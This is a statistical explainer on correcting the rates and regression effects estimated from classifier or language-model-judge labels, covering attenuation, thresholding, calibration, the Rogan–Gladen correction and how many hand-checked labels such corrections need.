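The classical correction, which divides a slope by the correlation between two readings, overcorrects when the readings are hard labels. Suppose two runs of the classifier make independent errors with the same error rates. Each label's covariance with the truth contains one factor of J, so the covariance between the two labels contains J². Their correlation is

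J²θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)] = Jκ

In the example, the correlation is 0.43 rather than 0.47, so dividing the measured 9.5 points by it gives 22 points instead of 20. The overshoot is small because J is close to 1. If J were 0.5, the "corrected" difference would be twice the true one.

Economists face this problem when they use a second variable, called an instrument, to correct for errors in the first. Instrumental-variable methods for binary variables usually assume that the error rates are the same at every value of the instrument. Haider and Stephens (2020) show in *Correcting for Misclassified Binary Regressors Using Instrumental Variables* that this assumption fails in routine applications, and they propose an estimator that does not require it.

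### Corrections for machine-made labels in regression

Most of this theory predates machine learning, but social scientists seldom applied it when they began using classifiers on large collections of text. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, reviewed 48 studies that classified text automatically. Of these, 85% reported a measure of the classifier's performance, such as precision or recall, but only one study corrected its results for the classifier's errors.

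In *How Using Machine Learning Classification as a Variable in Regression Leads to Attenuation Bias* (2021), the sociologist Han Zhang shows that putting a classifier's hard labels into a regression generally attenuates either the slopes or the marginal effects. A marginal effect is the change in the outcome's probability per unit of an explanatory variable. Zhang proposes several estimators that use a validation sample to correct this bias, reports that they work in simulations, and applies them to two of 18 recent articles from leading journals.

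Zhang's approach, as TeBlunthuis and colleagues describe it, needs only summary figures about the classifier. It uses the false positive and false negative rates when the label is the outcome, as Hausman and colleagues' model does. When the label is an explanatory variable, it uses the precision and the negative predictive value, the two quantities that make up κ. A researcher could therefore apply it using a published error table, without access to the validation cases.

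TeBlunthuis and colleagues got less favorable results when they tested the approach in simulations. In one simulation, the explanatory variable was positive in half the cases, the classifier was 72% accurate, and its errors were unrelated to the outcome. Datasets ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 cases, of which 100 to 400 had hand-assigned labels. Zhang's approach left considerable bias when the hand-labelled sample was much smaller than the full dataset. Estimates from two other published methods converged on the true value, as did those from the team's own method, which models how the errors depend on the other variables. The team used its own implementation of Zhang's approach, so Zhang's original estimators may perform differently.

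The team suspects that the bias comes from leaving out how common positives are. Their simulated regression included a control, a second explanatory variable correlated with the first. Positives are then more common at some values of the control than at others, so precision varies too, and a single overall precision cannot capture that variation.

Controls also change the attenuation. In the rare-harm example, suppose the regression includes a control that accounts for half the variance in the true label, such as a measure of the user's earlier distress. The control removes half of the true variation but much less of the error, so the attenuation factor falls from 0.47 to 0.30. Part of the missing effect then shows up in the control's coefficient, so earlier distress could appear to matter even if it had no effect of its own. TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn that random label errors are certain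 to bias a coefficient towards zero only in least squares regressions with a single explanatory variable. In regressions with several variables, or in logistic regression, random errors can also push a coefficient away from zero.

More recent work in economics addresses the common case where the hand-labelled sample is tiny compared with the full dataset. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) shows that when errors are few but the dataset is large, treating labels as true values produces confidence intervals of about the right width around the wrong centre. The paper tests this on job advertisements that a highly accurate language-model classifier had labelled as offering remote work or not. For most occupations, the uncorrected estimate of the relationship between remote work and wages fell outside the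 corrected confidence interval.

Their correction estimates the bias and adds it back. In a regression without controls, this amounts to multiplying the uncorrected slope by 2 − κ, which is close to the exact multiplier, 1/κ, when κ is near 1. With a κ of 0.95, the multipliers are 1.050 and 1.053. In the rare-harm example they are 1.53 and 2.11, so the correction would raise the measured 9.5 points to only 14.5, short of the true 20. The approximation depends on false positives being a small share of the flagged cases, and here they are more than half.

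## What cutting a score at a threshold does

Many hard labels start as scores, such as the ratings from 0 to 10 in Moore and colleagues' study. Part of the bias in these labels comes from cases the classifier can't distinguish, and part comes from cutting the score at a threshold, a step researchers can skip.

Whether skipping the threshold helps depends on whether the score is calibrated, meaning that it equals the probability that an output is harmful. For example, 20% of outputs with a calibrated score of 0.2 are harmful.

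### Berkson error

With classical error, readings scatter around the truth. With a calibrated score, the truth scatters around the score. Of 100 outputs that score 0.2, about 20 have a true value of 1 and about 80 have a true value of 0. No single output has a true value of 0.2, but the differences cancel. Statisticians call this Berkson error, after Joseph Berkson. If S is the score and Z the truth, then

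Z = S + E, where E averages zero at every value of S

Since E also averages zero over all outputs, the average score equals the true rate. Researchers can therefore estimate a level without knowing the sensitivity or the false positive rate.

The score also gives an undiluted slope when it is the explanatory variable. Suppose again that 40% of users return after a harmless conversation and 60% after a harmful one. Among conversations that score 0.2, a fifth are harmful, so 44% of users return. Among those that score 0.8, 56% return. The return rate rises by 12 points as the score rises by 0.6, or 20 points per unit, which is the true difference between harmful and harmless conversations. This works only if users return equally often after low-scoring and high-scoring harmful conversations, and the same holds for harmless ones.

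Cutting a score at a threshold destroys the Berkson property, because the truth no longer averages out to the recorded value. With a cut at 0.5, every output that scored 0.8 is recorded as 1, although only 80% of these outputs are harmful, and every output that scored 0.2 is recorded as 0, although 20% of those are harmful.

### Three scores and two thresholds

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 10,000 outputs one of three scores:

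| Score | Outputs | Truly harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 800 | 160 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 160 |
| Total | 10,000 | 410 |

The true rate is 4.1%, and so is the average score. A threshold of 0.5 flags only the 200 outputs with the top score, while a threshold of 0.1 also flags the 800 in the middle. The formulas for J and κ from the previous section then give:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
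|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 2% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 39% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 7.1% |
| J | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| κ | 0.77 | 0.31 |

The higher threshold gives about half the true rate, and the lower one gives more than twice the true rate. If the labeler has the same error rates on two models, the lower threshold is better for measuring the absolute difference between them, because it preserves 71% of the difference instead of 39%. The higher threshold is better for studying what follows a harmful conversation, because it would show a 15.5-point difference in return rates, while the lower one would show 6.2 points.

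No single threshold suits all three uses. Researchers could get the level right by flagging all 200 outputs with the top score and a random 210 of those in the middle. False positives and misses would then balance, and the flagged rate would be 4.1%. But J and κ would both be 0.47, so differences in either kind of study would shrink by more than half.

Cuts near 0.5 tend to undercount rare categories, because many of the rare cases never score high enough. In the example, 250 of the 410 harmful outputs score 0.2 or less. *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* measured this effect in North Carolina voter data, using a classifier that estimates each voter's race. Labelling each voter with the most probable group gave a count of Black voters 28.2% below the self-reported count. Poor calibration accounted for 16.3 percentage points of this gap and the cut for the other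 11.9. For Asian voters, the cut turned a 10.8% overcount from the scores into a 20.1% undercount from the hard labels.

### Scores as outcomes

The Berkson property prevents bias in a regression when the score is the explanatory variable, but not in a comparison where the score is the outcome. Hyslop and Imbens (2001), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, established both results for measurements that are optimal predictions of the truth. Using such a measurement as the outcome biases the estimate towards zero.

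In the three-score example, harmful outputs have an average score of 0.39 and harmless ones 0.03, a gap of about 0.37. Suppose a new model halves the true rate of harmful outputs to 2.05%, but the mix of scores among harmful outputs and among harmless outputs stays the same. The average score then falls only from 4.1% to 3.35%, which is 37% of the true improvement. Even hard labels would do better here, preserving 71% of the improvement with a threshold of 0.1.

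The scores understate the improvement because they are no longer calibrated for the new model. Only 66% of its outputs that score 0.8 are harmful. If the scores were calibrated for each model separately, the difference in average scores would be right. Whether they are calibrated depends on whether the classifier can detect what made the new model safer. If the new model refuses more requests, the classifier can detect the refusals and will lower its scores. But a classifier that can't check medical facts will go on giving similar scores if the model is safer because its medical advice is now correct.

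Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud studied this problem with satellite images in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*. Researchers who evaluate aid programmes often lack household surveys, so they use wealth predicted from images as the outcome. Pettersson and colleagues trained such a model on surveys from 30 African countries. In places held out from training, predicted wealth rose by an average of only 0.79 points for each point of true wealth. They prove that if predictions rise by k for each unit of truth, and are otherwise unrelated to the treatment, the estimated effect is k times the true effect, where k equals J for a hard label.

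In their simulation, uncorrected predictions recovered 53.5% of the true effects. The simplest correction estimates k on labelled data held out from training, then divides the estimated effects by k. This brought them to within 1% of the truth on average. The correction requires k to be the same in treated and untreated places. For a comparison of two AI models, the equivalent requirement is that equally harmful answers from both models get the same scores on average.

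### Thresholds in regressions with controls

Studies of what follows a harmful conversation usually include control variables, such as the conversation's length. In *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration*, Kurbucz (2026) works out when a score can replace the true label in such a regression. In this setting, the researcher knows the score, the controls and the outcome for every case, but never the true label.

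The score must be calibrated given the controls. If length is a control, for example, 20% of the conversations that score 0.2 must be harmful at every length, not just on average across lengths. The score must also be unrelated to the outcome once the truth and the controls are known, and it must vary among cases with the same controls, or there is nothing to compare. If these conditions hold and the effect is the same for everyone, regressing the outcome on the score and the controls recovers the true effect.

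A correct probability satisfies the calibration condition if it uses all the information in the controls and more. A harm classifier that reads only the last message may fail the condition if the researcher controls for the user's earlier history. Researchers with a validation sample can test the condition by checking whether the scores or the controls predict the difference between the reference label and the score.

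If researchers cut the score first, they dilute the effect by a factor that they can calculate. Let s be a case's score minus the average score of cases with the same controls, and let h be its hard label minus the average hard label of those cases. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, derives a general formula for any number of groups. For a yes-or-no label it reduces to

κ = average of (h × s) / average of h²

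The formula contains no reference labels. Its numerator measures how closely the hard label follows the truth, which would ordinarily require knowing the truth. But if the score is calibrated given the controls, the truth minus the score averages zero for every combination of score and controls, so the researcher can use the score in place of the truth without changing the result.

Without controls, κ is the average score of the flagged cases minus the average score of the unflagged ones. In the three-score example, this is 0.80 − 0.026 = 0.77 for the higher threshold and 0.32 − 0.01 = 0.31 for the lower, the same values as before.

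Researchers can therefore estimate the dilution before they look at any outcomes. However, anyone who trusts the scores enough to calculate κ from them could also put the scores directly into the regression, which is called the soft estimator. The formula is more useful for deciding whether an analysis that already uses hard labels needs to be redone. Kurbucz describes a companion paper that uses the formula to build a diagnostic, which compares the expected errors of the soft estimator, hard labels, and a regression on hand-labelled cases alone.

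### Tests of the formula

The companion paper tests the formula on simulated datasets of 3,000 cases, with calibrated scores and a true effect of 1. The soft estimator averaged between 0.98 and 1.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the formula predicts a κ of 0.248, and hard labels gave an average estimate of 0.251. With a threshold of 0.95, the predicted κ is 0.153, and the average estimate was 0.188, a difference within simulation error.

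A higher threshold raised κ in the three-score example, but here it lowers κ because of the regression's controls. The regression compares flagged and unflagged cases that have the same control values. Most cases that score above 0.95 have control values that predict a high score, so the unflagged cases they are compared with have high scores too. The two groups therefore differ little in how often they are truly positive.

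Some researchers try to avoid errors by keeping only the cases about which the classifier is confident. In the same simulations, this was often much worse than using every score. The mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true effect) was 1.6 times the soft estimator's with a confidence cutoff of 0.75, and 456 times with a cutoff of 0.95. At the higher cutoff, only about 57 of the 3,000 cases remained, so the estimates varied widely, and their average was also off by about 2.6. The paper's formula for this procedure predicts a bias of only −0.3, so dividing by its attenuation factor would not have corrected the estimate.

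Calibrated scores can also be less informative than a smaller number of hand labels. Another simulation compared the soft estimator on 2,000 scored cases with an ordinary regression on 500 hand-labelled ones. The soft estimator's mean squared error was 394 times the regression's when the scores varied little among cases with the same controls, and 1.71 times the regression's when they varied most. The paper says that the soft estimator does better in the last setting, but a ratio of 1.71 means that it does worse there too.

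Automated scores are easy to produce in large numbers, though, and the soft estimator's mean squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of cases. At that rate, matching the error from the 500 hand-labelled cases would take about 3,400 scored cases in the best setting and about 790,000 in the worst. A developer with millions of scored conversations could still gain from using them, provided the scores are calibrated.

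### When soft scores do worse

The soft estimator did worse than hard labels in the companion paper's test on real data. The test used census records for 30,162 Americans to estimate how many more years of education high earners have than other people of the same age, sex and working hours. The true figure in the data is 2.02 years. The researcher hid most people's incomes and trained a classifier to predict high income from further details such as occupation and marital status. With 2,000 labelled people, hard labels gave about 1.86 years and soft scores about 3.21. Using only the labelled people gave the most accurate estimate.

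The paper divides 1.86 by 2.02 to get a κ of about 0.92 and concludes that the threshold did little damage. It attributes the soft estimator's error to the difficulty of modelling how the controls relate to the score and the outcome. But the numbers are also consistent with the threshold doing more damage. If the outcome rises in a straight line with the score, given the controls, then hard labels shrink whatever slope the soft scores produce, and κ is 1.86 / 3.21, or about 0.58. On this reading, the hard labels came close to the truth because two large errors nearly cancelled. Something inflated the relationship by 59%, and the threshold then removed 42% of the result.

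Occupation could be the source of the inflation. Professionals tend to have more education than other people with the same income, so a score based partly on occupation predicts education directly. This breaks the condition that the score has no further connection with the outcome. Kurbucz found evidence of such a direct connection in the same census data, with race as the hidden variable and high income as the outcome. For one contrast between racial groups, the soft estimate was −0.584, while the recorded data gave −0.079. Recalibrating the scores didn't help.

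Harm classifiers could easily have the same flaw. If a classifier gives higher scores to long, emotional conversations, and people who have such conversations return more often regardless of harm, the soft estimator will attribute some of those returns to harm.

The soft estimator did better when the score had little direct connection with the outcome. Kurbucz estimated differences in voter turnout between racial groups for 464,700 registered voters in one North Carolina county, using only the census's race probabilities for each surname. In the benchmark, which used voters' self-reported race, turnout among Hispanic voters was 0.551 standard deviations below that of white voters in the same precinct. Soft scores gave a gap of 0.520, and hard labels gave 0.454. For Asian voters, the benchmark gap was 0.525, compared with 0.524 from soft scores and 0.428 from hard labels. Soft scores were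 worse only for the much smaller gap between Black and white voters, where the benchmark was 0.076, soft scores gave 0.011, and hard labels gave 0.040. Kurbucz attributes this to national surname probabilities that don't quite fit a single county.

Hard labels can also make a biased result look precise. In a simulation with four groups and 8,000 cases, Kurbucz replaced each set of probabilities with the most likely group. The 95% confidence interval for one contrast became 39% narrower and contained the true value only 1% of the time. With the probabilities rounded to steps of 0.2 instead, the interval contained the true value 91% of the time. A grader's rough score can therefore be worth storing even when a safety report publishes only a yes or a no.

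### When calibration drifts

Scores are never perfectly calibrated, and calibration can worsen after researchers have checked it. Suppose that the true probability differs from the score by at most δ for every combination of score and controls. The companion paper gives a limit on the resulting bias in the soft estimator, as a fraction of the true effect:

δ × average of |2S − 1| / (2V*)

Here V* is the average of s², the variance of the score among cases with the same controls. Kurbucz clarifies that this limit applies to a version of the estimator that requires knowing what the average outcome would be if the scores were perfectly calibrated. For the usual version, which uses the actual average outcome at each value of the controls, the limit is

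δ × average of |s| / V*

and this is never more than δ / √V*. In the simulations that tested the threshold formula, V* was about 0.02, so a calibration error of five percentage points could bias the effect by up to 36%. The limit grows as V* shrinks, which means that controls that explain most of the score make a study more fragile. The bias is always proportional to the true effect, so miscalibration alone cannot create an effect where there is none.

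When harm is rare, a small calibration error can distort the estimated level of harm much more than the slope. In the three-score example, an error of at most one percentage point could change the slope by no more than 4%. But if 2% of the outputs that score 0.01 were harmful instead of 1%, the true rate would be 5.0%, while the average score would still be 4.1%. Errors at the lowest scores affect the level most because most outputs have those scores.

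Overconfident scores are too extreme, so the estimated effect is diluted again. Suppose the share of harmful outputs rises by only 0.6 percentage points for each percentage point of score. An outcome that depends only on whether the output is actually harmful then rises with the score 60% as fast as it would if the scores were calibrated, so the soft estimator finds 60% of the true effect.

### How well calibrated language-model judges are

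Pettersson and colleagues argue that Berkson error is a natural model for predictions from a system trained to minimise its errors, because training tends to remove any pattern in the errors that the system could exploit. A language model that researchers only ask for a probability has not been trained this way on their task.

Studies of language-model judges have mostly found that they are overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reported this in tests of 14 models on JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) also describes judges as systematically more confident than their accuracy justifies.

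Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked 13 models for the probability that an answer was correct, on eight tasks that included mathematics, coding and summarising. "Positive" here means correct instead of harmful, but swapping the labels does not change calibration error. For eight small open models, the stated probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by an average of 39 percentage points.

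The study also reports Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. A judge that always answered 50% would score 0.25. The eight small models averaged 0.414 and four somewhat larger ones averaged 0.299. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic and the only frontier model in the study, scored 0.232, slightly better than always answering 50%. These figures come from just 40 questions per task, all answered by small models, and simple text-matching rules decided most of the correct labels for two of the tasks.

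Newer models may do better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested frontier models' confidence in their own answers to multiple-choice questions, and two had better Brier scores than the human tester. It also found that newer models are not always better calibrated than older ones. These results are only indirect evidence about judges, because the models were answering questions and not grading other models' outputs.

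Researchers can recalibrate a judge by fitting a curve that makes its stated probabilities more accurate, but the curve may not work on another task. When Afrin and Shihab fitted a standard two-parameter curve on one task and applied it to another, it made the small models' probabilities worse in 34% of cases. A one-parameter curve fitted to only 16 labelled answers from the new task made them worse in 9%.

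Recalibration also changes what a fixed threshold means. In one test, the judges initially gave 74% of answers a probability of at least 0.5. After recalibration on other tasks, only 37% of the same answers reached that threshold. A developer that recalibrated its grader and kept the old threshold could therefore report a large change in harm even though the outputs had not changed.

None of these studies tests the very low probabilities that matter for rare harms. If a grader gives most conversations a score of 0.0001, the estimated rate depends on whether one in 10,000 of them is harmful or one in 1,000. Checking this by hand takes many labels. If reviewers read 3,000 such conversations and found no harm, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the harmful share is below about one in 1,000.

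## Correcting a rate with the classifier's error rates

Researchers who have only hard labels, or scores they can't trust, can still correct a flagged rate if they know how often the classifier errs. The flagged rate is p = f + Jθ. Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by J gives

θ = (p − f) / J

This formula is named after Rogan and Gladen, whose *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) calls the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is. In the rare-harm example, the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and flags 0.1899% of answers. The corrected rate is (0.1899% − 0.1%) / 0.899 = 0.1%, which is the true rate.

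When harm is rare, the corrected rate depends far more on the false positive rate f than on the sensitivity q. If the researchers believed that q was 80%, an error of ten percentage points, they would get 0.11%, which is still close. If they believed that f was 0.05%, an error of only 0.05 percentage points, they would get 0.16%.

### Using precision instead

Many publications report precision and recall but no false positive rate. Researchers can still make the correction, because there are two ways to write the share of all cases that are both harmful and flagged. It is the true rate times the sensitivity, and it is also the flagged rate times the precision. Therefore

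θ = p × precision / sensitivity

In the example, 0.1899% × 0.474 / 0.90 is again 0.1%.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reports a precision of 0.35 and a sensitivity of 0.78 for a label unrelated to safety. The label marks conversations in which people mainly express themselves instead of asking for information or getting something done. The true rate would be 0.35 / 0.78, or 45%, of the flagged rate, which the researchers treat as "a noisy upper bound". The 45% comes from about 50 hand-checked conversations per country and applies elsewhere only if conversations of this expressive kind are equally common there.

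Precision depends on how common harm is. The classifier in the rare-harm example has a precision of 99.9% on a test set where half the answers are harmful, 90% where 1% are, and 47% where 0.1% are. If researchers measured precision on the half-harmful test set and applied it to live traffic, they would calculate a corrected rate of 0.1899% × 0.999 / 0.90 = 0.21%, which is further from the true rate of 0.1% than the raw rate of 0.1899% is.

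Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this point to argue for correcting with sensitivity and the false positive rate, which, unlike precision, can stay the same when the mix of cases changes. In a simulation, they kept the share of correct answers in the test data at 50% and varied it from 25% to 75% in the validation sample. The Rogan–Gladen correction remained unbiased, while the alternatives they tested, including prediction-powered inference, did not. The simulation kept the classifier's error rates constant, an assumption that may not hold when developers reuse those rates for another model.

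OpenAI's deception monitor, which flagged about 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers in real traffic, is a good test of the precision formula. With the precision and recall that OpenAI measured on an internal dataset, the formula gives 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84, or about 2.0%, which suggests that the raw rate was nearly right. But that holds only if deception was about as common in the dataset as in traffic. Other compositions imply a different f, and a different answer:

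| Deceptive share of the dataset | Implied false positive rate | Corrected rate in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 2.2% | −0.1% |

Developers often build such datasets with a much higher share of positives than real traffic has, so the first row isn't a safe default. A precision figure is of little use for correcting a rate unless the developer also reports how common positives were in the data used to measure it.

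### How many reference labels the correction needs

So far the error rates have been known exactly. In practice they are estimates from a validation sample, and their uncertainty carries over into the corrected rate. Suppose the classifier labels n cases, and the validation sample contains m₁ true positives and m₀ true negatives. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, which in the notation used here is

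[p(1 − p)/n + θ²q(1 − q)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / J²

The first term is the sampling noise in the flagged rate. The second comes from uncertainty about the sensitivity, and it is tiny for a rare harm because it contains θ². The third comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, and it is not reduced in the same way because 1 − θ is close to 1. Dividing by J² magnifies all three terms when the classifier is weak. With a J of 0.3, the standard error is 3.3 times what it would be without the division.

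In the rare-harm example, suppose the classifier labels a million answers and the researchers have 100 validated positives. The standard error then depends almost entirely on the number of validated negatives:

| Validated negatives | Standard error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.111 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.036 |
| 100,000 | 0.013 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.007 |

With 1,000 validated negatives, the uncertainty is as large as the 0.1% rate that the researchers want to measure. Reducing the standard error of f to 0.01 points takes about 100,000 validated negatives, and the corrected rate's standard error is slightly larger. Labelling more answers automatically hardly helps, because the million answers already contribute only about 0.005 points to the standard error.

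### Intervals that include the validation sample

A confidence interval based only on the million automated labels would leave out nearly all of this uncertainty. Lee and colleagues build intervals from all three terms. They also calculate the error rates as if the validation sample had one more correct label and one more wrong label in each class, positive and negative.

That small adjustment matters a great deal for rare harms. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 validated negatives will include no false positives. Researchers who then took f to be zero would report a corrected rate of 0.21%, with an interval from about 0.19% to 0.23% that excludes the true rate. With the adjustment, the interval runs from 0 to about 0.32%, which is too wide to be of much use but reflects the uncertainty about f.

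Lee and colleagues tested their intervals in simulations with 1,000 automated labels and 200 reference labels. The simulated judge rejected 70% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. Their intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, whatever that accuracy was. Ordinary intervals around the raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

The team also used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Neither test involved error rates near 0.1%.

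### Estimates below zero

The corrected rate is negative whenever the flagged rate is lower than the estimated false positive rate. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) lists this as one of the correction's main limitations, since a negative prevalence is meaningless. It isn't a rare accident either. In the example with 1,000 validated negatives, it happens about a quarter of the time:

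| False positives found | Probability | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.21% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 18% | −0.01% |
| 3 or more | 8% | −0.12% or lower |

A common response is to replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a comparison of AI and human reviews of scientific papers, where GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments were similar. In the validation sample, GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of 3.2%, so the correction changes any flagged rate below 3.2% to zero. Because the estimate is based on only three errors, the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 9%. The study's confidence intervals include this uncertainty by drawing new error rates in each of 10,000 simulated repetitions.

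Replacing negative estimates with zero raises the lowest estimates and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average is too high. In the table above, it rises from 0.10% to about 0.114%. If the harm never occurred, the average would be about 0.04%. *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) describes the same upward bias in simulations of disease surveys.

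For a single corrected rate, this bias is small compared with the noise. It becomes a problem when a developer averages many corrected rates, each with its own validation sample, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. The developer can avoid this by keeping the negative values until after averaging.

A Bayesian estimate can't be negative because its prior distribution covers only possible rates. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* found that the Bayesian estimate's errors were acceptable in datasets where the Rogan–Gladen estimate fell outside the possible range. But the Bayesian posterior mean is above zero even for a harm that never occurs, and when there are few validated negatives, the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

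*Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that no correction can recover the true rate from a batch in which the classifier flags nothing. The paper examines an automated check on AI agents that handle transactions. The check caught only about a fifth of known defect patterns, and it flagged no conversations in one batch.

Zero flags can still put an upper limit on the defect rate. If the check's sensitivity in that batch were 20%, zero flags in 1,000 conversations would rule out a defect rate above about 1.5% with 95% confidence. But the sensitivity may have been lower, because the check may have been unable to detect the particular defects in that batch. Even when such a check flags cases, the corrected rate can be imprecise. For a flagged rate of 10%, the paper calculates true rates from 29% to 56%, depending on the error rates assumed.

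### When the raw rate is closer to the truth

Lee and colleagues prove that, for a classifier with equal error rates, the corrected rate has less bias than the raw rate once the validation sample is large enough. But an estimate's mean squared error depends on its variance as well as its bias, and Greiner (2003) showed in *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator* that this error can be larger for the corrected rate than for the raw one. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Greiner derived this result with an approximation and confirmed it by simulation.

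In the rare-harm example, the raw rate is 0.09 percentage points too high, with almost no noise. With 1,000 validated negatives, the corrected rate is right on average but has a standard error of 0.11 points, so it is typically further from the truth than the raw rate. With more than about 1,500 validated negatives, the corrected rate is typically closer.

Near the crossing point, where misses and false positives cancel, the raw rate has almost no bias to correct. If the true rate were 1%, the raw rate would typically be within about 0.01 percentage points of it, while the corrected rate, with the same 1,000 validated negatives, would have a standard error of 0.12 points. But researchers need the error rates to know where the crossing point is, so they can't assume the raw rate is accurate. They can publish both rates so that readers see how much the result depends on the correction.

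### When hand labels alone are better

If the correction needs 100,000 hand-labelled answers, the researchers may not need the classifier. A random sample of that size would contain about 100 harmful answers and would estimate the true rate directly, with a standard error of 0.010 percentage points. Using the same 100,000 labels to correct the rate from the classifier's million labels gives a standard error of 0.013 points. An unlimited number of automated labels would reduce this only to 0.012.

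Lee and colleagues worked out when the classifier is worth using. They compare two ways of spending a fixed number of hand labels, with automated labels free and unlimited. If the classifier has the same error rate e on positives and negatives, the corrected rate has the smaller variance in large samples when

θ(1 − θ) > e(1 − e) / (1 − 2e)²

For rare outcomes, the classifier's error rate, e, must be lower than the true rate. It must be just below 1% when the true rate is 1%, and just below 0.1% when the true rate is 0.1%. At a true rate of 50%, where automated labels help most, e must be below about 15%.

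Requiring equal error rates is unusually strict for a harm classifier, because missing a tenth of the cases of a rare harm makes the estimate only slightly worse. The variance formula gives a more realistic condition. With a sensitivity of 90%, the correction beats hand labelling if the false positive rate is below about 72% of the true rate. The example doesn't meet this condition, because its false positive rate equals the true rate. If f were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the corrected rate would have about a quarter of the variance of hand labelling.

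On a 2026 conference poster, Lee and colleagues report that none of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat hand labelling, though stronger judges came closer. People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so a classifier that applies written safety rules could do better than these judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* found that prediction-powered inference uses the same hand labels more efficiently than correcting with the classifier's error rates.

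### Where to spend the hand labels

Researchers can also reduce the uncertainty by choosing which cases to validate. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for the best ratio of negatives to positives when error rates are small:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √(f / (1 − q))

For the rare-harm example, this gives about 53 negatives for each positive, whereas minimising the variance formula directly gives about 105. The rule uses the flagged rate in place of the true rate, which is a poor approximation here. Lee and colleagues suggest getting rough error rates for the rule from a pilot sample of perhaps ten cases of each kind, but ten negatives are too few to give even a rough estimate of a false positive rate of 0.1%.

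Checking flagged cases from the traffic takes much less work than checking random negatives, because every false positive is among the flags. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged answers in the example, they can estimate the precision, 47%, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If they also use 100 validated positives to estimate the sensitivity, the precision formula gives the true rate with a standard error of about 0.005 points. That is less than half the uncertainty left by 100,000 validated negatives.

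Reviewing only flagged answers doesn't reveal how many cases a detector missed. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tests detectors for psychological risk factors in chatbot answers. Reviewers checked every flag in one set of real conversations, and precision ranged from 66% to 97% across detectors. The researchers could not estimate recall or the true rate where the checked answers weren't a representative sample of all responses.

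Multiplying the flagged rate by the precision still gives a lower bound on the harmful rate, because it counts only the harmful cases that were flagged. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used word lists to find users mistreating chatbots. Its word list for hate flagged 0.010% of messages, but a language-model judge rated only 1.3% of the flags it checked as genuine, so the lower bound is one or two messages in a million. The study checked at most 80 flags per category, so the 1.3% probably comes from a single genuine case.

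Misses are hard to find because they are scattered among the unflagged cases. In the rare-harm example, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 unflagged answers to find one. Researchers therefore tend to measure sensitivity on positives collected elsewhere, and the result depends on which positives they choose. For the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI tested a monitor of its internal coding agents. The monitor's sensitivity was 97.6% on 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as severe misbehaviour and 69% on 63 borderline transcripts. Dividing by 0.69 instead of 0.976 would raise a corrected rate by 41%.

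The monitor flagged severe misbehaviour at a rate of 0.01% for both models OpenAI compared. One false alarm per 10,000 cases could produce that rate, even if recall were perfect.

### Pinterest's daily measurements

Dobi and colleagues describe the system Pinterest uses to measure the share of views that go to violating content. Every day, the system draws a random sample of images and other posts for each policy. A post is more likely to be selected if it has more views or a higher risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A language model then labels the sampled posts, typically 10,000 to 100,000 a day per policy. When the system calculates the share, it gives less weight to posts that were more likely to be selected, so oversampling risky posts doesn't inflate the rate. In three policy areas, using the risk score put 6 to 11 times as many violating posts in the sample as selection by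 views alone.

When violations are rare, false positives account for most of the uncertainty as well as most of the bias, so Pinterest chooses the size of its validation sample based on how many non-violating posts it needs.

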